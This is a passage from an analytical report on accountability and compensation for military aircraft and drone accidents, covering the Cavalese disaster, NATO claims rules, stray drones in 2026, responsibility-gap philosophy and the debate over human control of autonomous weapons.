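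### Cavalese, 1998

On 3 February 1998 a US Marine Corps EA-6B Prowler, an electronic warfare jet, cut a cable-car line near the Italian ski resort of Cavalese. The cabin fell more than 260 feet, according to The Aviationist's *The Cavalese Cable Car Disaster Caused By A Low Flying EA-6B Prowler* (2023). All 20 people in it died: eight Germans, five Belgians, three Italians, two Poles, a Dutch citizen and an Austrian. The jet was flying from the base at Aviano, where the Marines had sent it to support operations in Bosnia. Because it had a crew aboard, the case is evidence about how allies handle such a disaster but not about autonomy.

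Before the Cavalese incident, military aircraft had hit ski-lift cables in the region four times without hurting anyone, according to *The Incident at Cavalese and Strategic Compensation* (2000), an article in the American Journal of International Law. When the mayor complained about low flying, NATO authorities replied that the training was safe.

A board of seven American officers and one Italian mainly blamed the crew, who had flown too fast and well below 1,000 feet. It also found that supervisors on the ground had failed to tell the crew about a 2,000-foot minimum altitude in the area. If that minimum was a condition of Italy's permission, the flight violated it, and the crew's ignorance would not have excused the United States.

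An Italian prosecutor tried to put the four crew members and three of their supervisors on trial for manslaughter. Jurisdiction depended on NATO's 1951 Status of Forces Agreement, which covers one member's troops in another member's country. Article VII gives the troops' own country the first right to prosecute offences committed in the course of official duty, and gives the host country the first right over most others. In July 1998 a judge in Trento ruled that the United States had the first right and dismissed the case.

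Italy's right to prosecute the supervisors was more debatable. The Marines' board recommended only disciplinary action against them, and the legal scholar Annalisa Ciampi argued that this might not have removed Italy's right. Her argument could matter in a collision involving a partly autonomous aircraft, because planners and commanders may make the most important mistakes, and their own armed force may discipline them without ever charging them.

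The pilot, Captain Richard Ashby, went on trial in North Carolina. Reuters reported that, after four weeks, an eight-man military jury acquitted him of charges over the deaths and of disobeying orders on safe flying. His map didn't show the cable, although it had been there for about 30 years. Ashby and his navigator had got rid of a videotape, and courts martial convicted both of obstructing justice. Ashby served about five months of a six-month sentence.

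The acquittal caused outrage in Italy. A committee of the Italian Chamber of Deputies later attributed the disaster to the crew's systematic violation of flight rules and criticised the US military's incomplete cooperation. The committee also assigned some responsibility to the American and Italian commanders at the base, who had a duty to make sure squadrons knew the local rules.

A partly autonomous jet would rely on stored terrain data instead of a paper map. If that data omitted the cable and the sensors missed it, the jet could hit the cable without anyone flying recklessly. A prosecutor would then have a weaker case than the one that failed against Ashby.

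The families also waited a long time for full compensation. In 1998 Congress set aside $20 million to rebuild the gondola. In early 1999, Senator Charles Robb proposed up to $2 million for each victim's family, or $40 million in all. The Senate approved the plan, but the House didn't, and negotiators dropped it. The Defense Department opposed it because the NATO agreement already provided a claims process and a direct payment might encourage later victims to demand the same. The objection was reasonable as a concern about a general rule, but Robb's bill covered only one accident, and Congress had already gone outside the NATO process to pay for the gondola.

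Italy ended the deadlock at the end of 1999 with a law that provided about $42 million for the families, or $2.1 million for each victim. The US ambassador confirmed that the United States would pay 75 per cent of the cost. The US share came to $31.5 million and Italy's to $10.5 million.

### How NATO countries divide a claim

The 75 per cent share comes from article VIII of the Status of Forces Agreement. Victims claim from the host country under the law that governs claims against its own armed forces. The host country pays them and then recovers part of the money from the country that sent the troops.

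| Who was responsible for a $10 million loss | Sending country or countries | Host country |
|---|---|---|
| One sending country alone | $7.5 million | $2.5 million |
| One sending country and the host | $5 million | $5 million |
| Two sending countries, but not the host | $4 million each | $2 million |

The host country pays part of the compensation even when it did nothing wrong. *The Incident at Cavalese and Strategic Compensation* explains that this gives the host's courts and legislators a reason not to award excessive sums at another country's expense. The cost to the host is modest compared with the benefit to victims, who can claim at home in their own language instead of suing a foreign government.

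Applying the host country's law can also greatly help victims. If an American jet based in Germany falls on a German house because of a software fault that nobody could have prevented, the homeowner can rely on Germany's strict liability for military aircraft, which a homeowner in Nevada doesn't have.

Remote supervision may create a gap in these rules, because the agreement defines a "force" as military personnel who are in the host country. A jet based at Aviano with a supervisor in Nevada is probably covered, since the agreement also applies to other events for which a force in Italy is legally responsible. Coverage is less certain if the jet only crosses Italy and nobody involved in the flight is there. NATO governments could settle this with a short supplementary agreement before such flights become routine.

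### The Foreign Claims Act

Where no such agreement applies, the Foreign Claims Act lets US military claims commissions pay residents of friendly foreign countries for deaths, injuries and damaged property. Claimants have two years to apply. As under the Military Claims Act, they don't have to prove negligence for harm from non-combat activities. The armed service can pay up to $100,000 for a claim. If the head of the service considers a larger claim justified, the Treasury can pay the rest.

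The Act generally excludes harm from combat, but the military can pay for an aircraft accident or malfunction that is only indirectly related to combat and happens while the aircraft is preparing for, going to or returning from a combat mission. If an armed drone's engine fails on the way home and the drone hits a foreign farmhouse, the farmhouse's owner could receive compensation.

The amount generally reflects local standards of compensation, so the payment for a similar death may be far smaller in a poor country than in a rich one. The Act is better than nothing for a family that would otherwise have no claim, but, like the Military Claims Act, it lets the organisation that caused the harm decide how much to pay.

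### Stray drones in countries at peace

On 10 March 2022 a Tu-141, a Soviet-designed reconnaissance drone weighing about six tonnes, crossed Romania and Hungary and crashed near student housing in Zagreb. It damaged dozens of cars but hurt nobody. Russia and Ukraine both denied having launched it. Croatia could easily show that somebody had violated its airspace, but it had to establish who had sent the drone before it could bring a claim.

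The cause of the damage can be uncertain too. When about 20 Russian drones entered Poland in September 2025, the roof of a house in the village of Wyryki was torn open. A Polish minister later acknowledged that a missile from an aircraft defending Poland had probably hit it. Russia could deny causing this damage, but Poland could reply that nobody would have fired the missile without the Russian drones.

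Several Ukrainian drones aimed at Russia strayed into the Baltic states in 2026. In late March, one hit a power station chimney and another exploded on a frozen lake, according to ČT24's *V Lotyšsku se zřítily dva cizí drony*. On 7 May, two more drones entered Latvia from Russia and damaged four empty tanks at an oil depot in Rezekne. Latvian police opened a criminal case. Dovhaniuk reports in *Latvian police confirm two drones crashed into oil depot in Rezekne* that Ukraine's foreign minister promised to apologise if the drones proved to be Ukrainian and to have been diverted by Russian interference. Höller (2026) reports in *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation* that the incident led to a top-level resignation in Latvia.

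Ukraine did apologise later that month, after a NATO fighter shot down one of its drones over Estonia. It apologised again on 18 October, when a drone crashed in Lithuania and damaged a moving car without hurting the person inside. Daily Baltic's *Ukraine apologises after drone crashes in Lithuania* (2026) reports that Ukraine offered to share information about the flight and suggested that Russian electronic warfare might have redirected the drone.

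Ukraine would have a better excuse in Russian interference for the first incident than for the last. Operators may be unable to recover a drone that receives false navigation signals, but by October Ukraine knew that such signals could send its drones across the border. Baltic foreign ministers had objected in April to the use of their airspace for attacks on Russia. Estonia's defence minister, Hanno Pevkur, had also urged Ukraine to keep its routes "as far from the NATO territory as possible", according to The Blaze's *Ukrainian military drone shot down over NATO country, prompting apologies* (2026). A state that keeps using a route after such warnings has arguably assumed the risk. Russia could still be responsible for its part in the damage if it deliberately diverted the drones.

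Russia's drones have done more serious harm. On 29 May 2026, one hit a block of flats in Galati, Romania, during an attack on Ukraine. Its explosives detonated, two people suffered minor injuries and about 70 had to leave the building, according to Ada Derana's *Nato condemns Russian recklessness after drone hits Romanian residential block* (2026). Business Standard's *Russian drone targeting Ukraine crashes into apartment block in Romania* reports that Romania called the flight a serious violation of international law and ordered a Russian consulate to close.

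Public accounts of these 2026 incidents mention apologies, criminal cases and diplomatic protests, but no payment by Ukraine or Russia. Latvia decided to pay victims itself. Before June 2026, a private owner in Rezekne could not get compensation under Latvian law because no Latvian institution had acted unlawfully and the government had not declared an emergency (BB.lv, *The Union of Greens and Farmers calls for compensation for damage*, 2026). Parliament then extended the civil protection law to cover damage from foreign military equipment (Jauns.lv, *Saeima pieņem grozījumus par kompensācijām militāru incidentu radītiem zaudējumiem*).

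Latvia now pays 90 per cent of direct damage, less any insurance payment, if the owner had insurance against military incidents or couldn't buy it. Owners who went without available insurance receive 75 per cent, according to Jauns.lv's Russian edition. The local council must decide on a claim for a damaged building within a month. This is much quicker than waiting for governments to agree on whose drone it was, and Latvia can still pursue the country that launched it.

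### Two accounts of the Black Sea collision

Governments may disagree about whether a collision took place. According to the United States, two Russian fighters repeatedly dumped fuel on a Reaper drone in international airspace on 14 March 2023 before one hit its propeller. Gould (2023) reports in *Russian jet, US drone crash over Black Sea, US military says* that the crew then had to bring the drone down in the sea. Russia's defence ministry denied any contact and said the drone had lost control after manoeuvring sharply.

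Two days later the United States released an edited video from the Reaper. It shows a fighter approaching and releasing fuel, then a break in the picture, then a bent propeller blade. The damage strongly supports the American account, but the camera didn't record the contact. Russia published no comparable recording to support its denial.

If the Reaper had been a civilian aircraft with passengers, their families would have faced the same dispute. Neither government had to give its data to a neutral investigator. The International Court of Justice can decide a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, so a state with strong evidence may still be unable to get a judgment. An advance agreement to exchange radar data, link logs and video after a collision would help, but rival powers are the least likely to sign one.

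### Accidents and attacks in war

The law of armed conflict defines an attack as an act of violence against an adversary. People planning an attack must check that the target is military, take feasible precautions to protect civilians and cancel the attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive. An engine failure that drops a surveillance drone on a house isn't an attack, because nobody used the drone as a weapon, so the rules on choosing targets don't determine whether the state acted lawfully.

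The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires "constant care" to spare civilians in military operations, not only in attacks. A commander who repeatedly sent a drone with a known engine fault over a town, when a route over open country would have worked as well, could breach that duty without intending to hurt anyone. The United States hasn't ratified the protocol but accepts many of its rules.

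Russia launched the drone that crashed in Galati as a weapon against Ukraine, so it had to take precautions in planning that attack. But a Romanian general, Gheorghe Maxim, said the crash was not "an attack from Russia against Romania". If he is right, Russia could still be responsible for violating Romanian airspace, but the crash alone would not show that anyone committed a war crime. The usual war crime of attacking civilians requires someone to intentionally direct an attack at them, and a navigation failure doesn't establish that intent.

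## Whether autonomy leaves nobody responsible

After most of the accidents described so far, investigators could point to a person's decision, even when the law excused that person or spared the state from paying. Some philosophers and campaigners expect more capable software to change this. They warn of a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm and nobody can fairly be blamed.

### Control and foresight

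Andreas Matthias named the problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He starts from the ordinary idea that people are responsible for something only if they knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently. The manual for a conventional machine describes what the machine will do, so an operator who follows it has that knowledge and control, and accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible.

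No manual can fully describe a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory. Matthias gives the example of a Mars rover that a technician steers from Earth with radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive. If the rover falls into a hole during a sandstorm, nobody blames the technician, and society bears the loss. In a second case, the rover steers itself, using what it has learned from its camera about which ground is easy to cross, and falls into another hole. The operator gave no command, and the programmer can reply that the learning method was sound and that the turn depended on data the rover collected on Mars. Matthias concludes that society must either stop using such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept a gap in which nobody can be held responsible for the harm.

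Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied a similar argument to weapons. He imagines an aircraft controlled by artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. If a person had done this, prosecutors would charge them with a war crime. Sparrow considers whom they could charge instead:

- The programmers may have warned the military of the risk, and they can't predict what a learning machine will do. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.
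- The commander accepted a risk by ordering the flight, but didn't control the choice of target if the machine really made it.
- Nobody can punish the machine, because it can't suffer.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their officers to control fully but are too young to bear full responsibility. He believes a just war requires someone to answer for each death, partly because relatives deserve to know who was responsible and why. An army that uses such weapons therefore wrongs the dead if nobody answers for their deaths, or wrongs the commander if it blames them for something they couldn't control.

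### The legal version of the gap

Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015), written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, argues that weapons that would select and attack targets without meaningful human control could leave nobody criminally responsible. Software can't form a criminal intent, and the people who built or launched it would usually not have intended the crime. A court can convict a soldier who commits an atrocity even if the commander had no warning, but there may be nobody to convict when a machine does the same. It could happen several times before any commander knew enough to have a duty to stop it.

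Human Rights Watch doubts that lawsuits would provide the missing accountability, because governments and their suppliers have immunities and software defects are hard to prove. It also argues that paying victims without establishing fault isn't accountability, because it punishes nobody. It wants a treaty banning these weapons. Ten years later, Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) similarly argued that a criminal court still needs evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness, which is hard to find when the cause was a learned behaviour, a misread sensor or a malfunction.

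The 2015 analysis treated American suppliers as immune from liability for almost anything that happened in war, but the Supreme Court's decision in *Hencely* has since narrowed that protection. The government's own immunities are still in place.

### From weapons to collisions

These arguments about weapons mostly concern deliberate killing. In Sparrow's example, somebody ought to be guilty of a war crime, so it is disturbing if nobody is. An accidental collision often involves no crime, even when both aircraft have pilots. At Moncks Corner, neither pilot had a good chance of seeing the other. If software fails in a similar way, a human pilot in its place would not have committed a crime either.

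Criminal law also reaches further in a collision than it does for war crimes, because some American military charges require only ordinary negligence.

Sparrow accepts that his argument may not apply to weapons that are merely unpredictable. He compares them to long-range artillery, where whoever orders the firing accepts that some shells will land in the wrong place and is responsible for the resulting deaths. A jet whose software discards a radar track is much more like a stray shell than a robot that bombs prisoners for reasons of its own.

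Matthias's argument carries over better because it doesn't depend on weapons or on anyone's intentions. His rover is beyond its operator's immediate reach, like a jet that has lost its control link. But the argument is strongest for a machine that changes its own behaviour while in use, and public accounts of collaborative combat aircraft describe engineers updating the software between flights. Engineers can test a fixed version before it flies, but they can't test every situation, and, as Matthias points out, a neural network doesn't store what it has learned as rules engineers can read.

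### Answering for the decision to fly

The most direct reply to Matthias and Sparrow is that people are responsible for choosing to use a system they can't fully predict. A commander may not know what the software will do in a particular encounter, but can know how often it fails. In the invented simulation described earlier, 26 of 1,000 encounters with aircraft that weren't broadcasting their position ended in a near collision despite the detect-and-avoid system. A commander who plans flights involving 100 such encounters should expect two or three near collisions, so the danger is foreseeable.

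The commander can also find out whether anyone has measured the jet's failure rate and, if nobody has, can keep the jet in closed airspace until somebody does.

The commander is responsible for choosing to expose people to a danger. Sparrow might object that this still blames the commander for something the software did, but the decision to take the risk was the commander's own. A commander who took a small, well-measured risk for a good reason may deserve no blame, even if two people die.

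The main disagreement is over whether a death that nobody is to blame for counts as a responsibility gap. The philosophers Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp argued in 2023 that responsibility gaps don't exist. In their view, if a designer, manufacturer or regulator was careless, that person deserves blame even though the machine directly caused the harm. If nobody was careless, nobody is to blame, as in many other accidents. They think the real problem is machines that are riskier than they should be.

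Autonomy does not seem to create a responsibility gap in collisions. A gap would require a death for which somebody ought to be blamed but no suitable person to blame. If everyone took proper care, the victims' families are owed compensation and an explanation, but punishing someone would be unjust. However, if software makes blameless deaths more common, families will be told more often that nobody did anything wrong. Officials who decide how many such deaths are acceptable should have to defend that decision publicly.

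*No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, published in the same journal as Sparrow's article, rejects the gap for a different reason. It argues that Sparrow relies on an incoherent idea of a machine that truly makes decisions but isn't responsible for them. In its view, the machine is responsible if it really decides, and otherwise the people whose decisions it carries out are responsible. Child soldiers, who make real decisions without full responsibility, are a good counterexample. However, there's no evidence that the software in these jets has anything like a child's understanding.

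In the University of Bern's *Who is responsible when an AI drone crashes?* (2026), the philosopher Vera Hoffmann-Kolss says autonomy alone doesn't make a machine responsible. It would also have to be aware of the good and bad consequences of its actions, and she doesn't believe current systems are.

### Sharing responsibility

Sparrow concludes that neither the programmer, the commander nor the machine can fairly take the blame. Schulzke replies in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the military chain of command can distribute responsibility among several people. In the sample case, the planner can answer for the wrong height, the engineers for the rule that discarded the track, and the commander for flying with a known weakness, so no one has to answer for everything.

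The people involved may blame one another. The planner can truthfully say that the jet would have avoided the aeroplane if the software had worked, and the engineers can say that the jet would have passed safely overhead at the correct height. Ethicists call this the problem of many hands. Blaming others is a weak legal excuse, because a careless act can incur liability without being the only cause of a death. It works better in practice if nobody recorded who made each decision, so named duty holders and signed risk decisions matter more when software does more of the flying.

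### War torts

Crootof (2016), in *War Torts*, accepts that an autonomous weapon may kill civilians without anyone being guilty of a crime. She opposes extending war crimes to cover negligence, because convicting people for a machine's unpredictable actions would be unjust and could weaken international criminal law. She would instead make the state pay for "war torts", which she defines as serious violations of the law of armed conflict for which a state is responsible. A tort is a civil wrong for which a victim can seek compensation.

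Crootof argues that states should be strictly liable for their autonomous weapons, since victims would find it almost impossible to prove who had been careless. Strict liability would also affect how often states use these weapons, because each additional mission would add to the damages a state could expect to pay, whereas under a negligence rule a state that takes reasonable care pays nothing however many missions it flies. A state could still defend itself by proving that the victim had knowingly taken an unreasonable risk. Crootof suggests a special tribunal, with independent representatives who could sue on behalf of victims who can't afford to.

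Crootof's evidence that states might agree to pay includes Iran Air Flight 655, the airliner that an American warship shot down in 1988. The United States never admitted fault, but in 1996 it agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million. She infers that states may object less to paying than to accepting moral blame. The families waited eight years for that agreement, which also shows why states should promise to pay before an accident happens.

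The 2016 proposal would do little for many collision victims, because it requires a violation of the law of armed conflict. There may be no violation when a surveillance drone falls on a house after an engine failure. A later article, *War Torts* (2022), proposes that states also pay for lawful acts that harm civilians, which could cover such a crash, but only in armed conflict. Germany's strict liability for military aircraft is a better model for peacetime training flights.

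Human Rights Watch is right that a payment doesn't punish anyone. This is a serious objection if somebody was reckless and the payment ends the inquiry, but a weak one if nobody was at fault, because refusing to pay would only leave the family worse off.

### No culprit, no payer or no proof

An official who tells a family that "nobody is responsible" may mean that nobody did anything wrong, that nobody has to pay, or that nobody knows what happened. Each case needs a different remedy.

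| Problem | Version of the sample case | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| No culprit | The height was right, and a rare kind of interference that thorough testing hadn't revealed made the software discard the track | Compensation without proof of fault |
| No payer | The height was right, officials knowingly accepted a weak sensor, and both the government and the supplier are protected from suit | Narrower immunities, or a right to compensation |
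| No proof | The jet's log kept no record of the discarded track | Better records, and access to them for the family |

Even when nobody has to pay compensation, the family may know exactly which officials accepted the sensor. Legislators and judges created that gap in liability, and it would also exist for a crewed aircraft with a badly designed part. In other cases, somebody may have been very careless but nobody can prove it. Investigators never found a clear cause for the loss of the Global Hawk over Afghanistan in 2011, but human error may still have been behind it.

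For the current generation of jets, finding someone to pay compensation and proving fault are probably more serious problems than finding someone responsible. Someone is likely to be responsible because the builders know that testing of these new aircraft is incomplete, and a person must still approve each flight. Autonomy makes compensation and proof harder to obtain because more of the decisions are made in design offices and more of the evidence is in software records.

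### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, worries about the opposite mistake of blaming a person who had little control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in a highly automated system, the nearest human operator can similarly absorb the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its designers.

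One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the tank the operators used to estimate it stayed full, so they thought there was too much water. They shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. Managers had ignored recurring trouble with clogged filters. But within two weeks the Los Angeles Times ran a headline blaming the accident primarily on "human error".

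Her other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot raised the nose until the aircraft stalled. The angle became so steep that the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the warning started again. Many news reports focused on the pilots' confusion, although Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors.

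Elish also criticises how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot can meet its standard if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails, the records show a working autopilot and a human error, even if people generally perform badly in sudden handovers.

The crumple zone idea can be taken too far. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and the Volvo's own automatic braking was off while Uber's system was driving. The safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors brought no charges against Uber. This looks like a crumple zone, but the driver had been looking at her phone instead of the road. She had a real opportunity to prevent the death, so it was fair to give her some of the blame, though it would have been unfair to blame only her.

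Elish expects operators to be wrongly blamed mainly after sudden, highly publicised accidents. A military jet hitting a civilian aeroplane fits that description. By contrast, the public blamed the software when a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Those faults had emerged slowly, and investigators had identified them before the story became widely known. Elish's evidence comes from selected cases and mostly concerns public opinion, so it can't show how often courts or military boards wrongly blame operators.

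The board that investigated the Reaper crash at Kanoya blamed the crew but not the automatic return to idle throttle. This is a partial military example of blaming the person nearest the accident. Boards investigating other Reaper accidents cleared the crew, so military investigators don't always do this.

### Experiments on shared blame

*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) tested how people divide blame between a human and a machine. Participants read about a car that killed a pedestrian, then rated how much each driver was to blame and how much each had caused the death. When two drivers shared control, one drove while the other monitored and could intervene. Either driver could be a human or a machine. Ratings of the machine combined those for the car and the company that made it.

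| Study | Participants | What it compared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | Cars with two drivers: two humans, two machines or one of each |
| 2 | 382 | Shared cars, an ordinary car and a fully automated car |
| 3 | 586 | The same kinds of car as Study 2, but the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five |

When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver about equally whether it was a human or a machine. When a human and a machine shared a car and both made mistakes, participants blamed the human more. In Study 2, when a machine was driving and a human failed to intervene, the human's average rating was about 70 and the machine's was 59.5. A fully automated car that made the same mistake alone received 75.6, so the machine's rating was about 16 points lower when a human also failed.

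Participants rated the human and the machine as equally competent, so a belief that machines can't do any better doesn't explain the result. The effect did not appear in Study 3, so it may depend on the kind of accident, and people may judge differently when an accident involves a hard choice between victims.

Awad and colleagues worry that juries could be too lenient towards manufacturers and conclude that national safety regulation may work better than lawsuits. For military aircraft, this concern applies most directly to suits against suppliers. The judges who decide claims against the US government may be less affected, but the experiments didn't test judges, military personnel, aircraft or a supervisor who had lost the link. Car drivers can usually brake at once, so the results are only suggestive about a supervisor with 12 seconds to respond and a satellite delay.

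If the effect carries over, it gives an armed force and its suppliers a bad incentive to keep a supervisor in charge on paper, because doing so could protect their reputations after a crash even if the supervisor had no practical way to prevent it.

### Who answers for the last 12 seconds

The supervisor in the sample case fits Elish's description of someone likely to absorb the blame. The collision is sudden and fatal, the supervisor is the nearest human, and the log records an alert before the impact. An early press statement could truthfully say that the supervisor received a warning and didn't prevent the collision, but it would leave out the 43 seconds in which the software had discarded the track and the supervisor had no link.

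Whether it is fair to blame the supervisor depends on the console. If it showed only a flashing light, the supervisor could not have acted in time, and blaming them would be the mistake Elish describes. If it gave a clear alert and had a button for an emergency climb, the supervisor had time to act and would deserve some of the blame if they missed the alert because they were looking at a phone. The planner, the engineers and the commander would still have to answer for their own decisions.

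Whoever sets the minimum warning time for a supervisor should have to show that trained people can act within it. Suppose the contract required the system to give at least 10 seconds' warning. The jet gave 12, so it met the requirement, and investigators who checked only the contract would fault only the supervisor, even if trained people could not have acted in time.

Clearing the supervisor does not create a responsibility gap, because investigators can still question the planner, who entered the wrong height, and the commander, who knew about the weak sensor. The deaths would be a blameless accident only if the height had been correct, the sensor had no known weakness, the collision had resulted from a software fault that thorough testing had missed, and the supervisor had done everything possible. Punishing the supervisor in that case, just so that somebody answered for the deaths, would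 be unjust and might leave the software fault in place for the next flight.

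## How much human control to require

Blaming supervisors for collisions they could not have prevented is unfair, so an armed force has to decide before a flight how much control people must have over the aircraft. Public debate about human control mostly concerns weapons, and the best-known demand in that debate is for "meaningful human control".

### Two conditions for meaningful control

Article 36, a British campaign group, called in 2013 for meaningful human control over each attack. In a 2016 briefing for the group, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes wrote that such control requires predictable technology, accurate information for the user, time for the user to act, and accountability afterwards. Someone who presses a fire button because a computer recommends it, without understanding the situation, does not have meaningful control. Governments could endorse the phrase while meaning different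 things by it, which helped it spread but made it a poor legal test.

In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. The second, tracing, requires at least one of those people to understand both what the system can do and that others can rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

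Neither condition requires anyone to hold the controls. Software that reliably keeps the aircraft clear of other traffic can satisfy the tracking condition even if nobody is watching. A supervisor with a hand on a joystick adds little control if the aircraft can't respond in time.

In the sample case, everyone involved had a reason to keep the jet away from other aircraft. The jet stopped responding to that reason when its software discarded the aeroplane's track, so it failed the tracking condition whatever the supervisor did. It did better on the tracing condition, because the commander had read the supplier's warning and accepted the risk. Because it failed the tracking condition, the jet was not under meaningful human control, even though there was no responsibility gap.

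The two conditions in the philosophers' account don't include a threshold. A system that keeps track of 96 per cent of light aircraft responds to the right reason most of the time, but an officer who has to approve a flight needs a more specific standard to judge whether that is enough.

### The American phrase

The US government prefers the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons since 2012, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise such judgment. A revision in January 2023 left the core of the directive unchanged, according to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023).

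"Control" suggests that a person can still affect what the weapon does, whereas a commander can exercise judgement entirely beforehand, by choosing the type of target, the area and the time. The word "appropriate" also lets the amount of judgement vary. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles has to fire within seconds, so its crew may use their judgement only when they switch it on. This flexibility is useful, but nobody can tell from the text alone whether a particular weapon has too little human involvement.

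The directive calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. When the Air Force calls its new jets semi-autonomous, it may mean how they fly, so the label doesn't show which category their weapons fall in.

In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. A week later Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the defence secretary with concerns about a rapid update, asking how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced people's ability to exercise judgement over force. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argued for a limited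 update of the definitions.

The 90 days ended on 3 September. In October, *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* in the Hindustan Times described the order and the existing definition but mentioned no new version, so the 2023 wording appears to be the latest public one.

The directive's wording excludes unarmed platforms such as the Global Hawk, however little control anyone has over them. It probably covers a collaborative combat aircraft designed to carry missiles, though one could argue about a flight on which the aircraft carries none.

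### Rules about force and failures of flight

Even when the directive covers an aircraft, it is mainly meant to prevent unintended engagements, in which a weapon uses force against something its operators didn't mean to attack. A jet flying into a light aeroplane doesn't count as an engagement.

The directive's first version shows the difference. It barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed aircraft from picking new targets if communications failed. The jet in the sample case would have complied, because it picked no target before it hit the aeroplane.

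An aircraft could also comply with a strict rule on the use of force and still endanger other air traffic. For example, requiring a pilot to personally approve every missile a jet fires does nothing to keep the jet at the right height on its way home. Conversely, a weapon that chooses its own targets inside a closed range might break the strict rule while posing almost no danger to civil aircraft.

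An armed force could apply some of the directive's weapon requirements to traffic avoidance with little rewording. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's status, and follow clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

### The Zaporizhzhia strike

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone flew into the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia with about five others. Hindustan Times, summarising a New York Times investigation, reports that operators had sent them towards a petrol station 14 km from the front line. The drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. The software reportedly chose the target, most likely propane tanks that its developers had trained it to recognise. The drone missed, hit the wall of a block of flats and exploded near people sheltering there. Three civilians died: Tetiana Bubynets, aged 19, Oleksiy Svirin, 41,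 and Roman Karpiy, 48.

This account relies on Ukrainian commanders, drone specialists and forensic investigators who examined the wreckage. The evidence was unusually good because the minicomputers inside two of the drones were unencrypted, so specialists could read their terrain images and target-recognition code. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, called it the first documented case of a Russian drone killing civilians with fully autonomous targeting.

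The people who launched this drone intended it to destroy something, so they had to follow the rules on planning an attack, even though it missed its target and hit a wall. In the sample case, nobody intended to use force, so investigators would instead examine the jet's height, sensor and alerts.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, asks who intended the three deaths, since the operators had chosen a category of target rather than a specific victim. Uncertainty about intent is a serious problem for a war crimes prosecutor, but not for a court deciding whether a planner was negligent in planning a jet's altitude.

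The strike also shows that human approval of a target doesn't ensure that the aircraft will fly accurately. The software seems to have aimed at the tanks and missed them. If an operator had selected the same tanks on a screen and let the software fly the last few seconds, the drone might have hit the same wall.

### What governments agreed in September

Governments negotiate about such weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties. The convention, adopted in 1980, already has protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

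On 4 September 2026 the convention's group of experts adopted a set of elements for a possible agreement, without deciding whether the agreement should be binding. According to the Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), the text wasn't yet public. An automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, records the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, outlining the contents to diplomats the following week. The text describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon and affirms that the law of armed conflict applies. It requires "control and human judgment" to ensure the weapons comply with that law. It also covers ways to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, and responsibility for its use.

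The description depends on what a system can do, not on its main purpose. The chair said this shortly before the adoption, according to a United Nations transcript of 4 September. A jet built mostly for reconnaissance could therefore count if it can select and attack targets by itself.

Diplomats argued at length over the order of a few words. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, a 2024 draft would have banned autonomous weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human control and judgement". The December 2025 draft (CCW GGE on LAWS, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text*) had "human judgement and control" instead. Israel objected that some readers would take this to mean continuous human control. In "control and human judgment", "human" applies only to "judgment", which lets a state argue that some of the control can come from the weapon's design. Human Rights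 Watch (2026) wanted "human" attached to both nouns.

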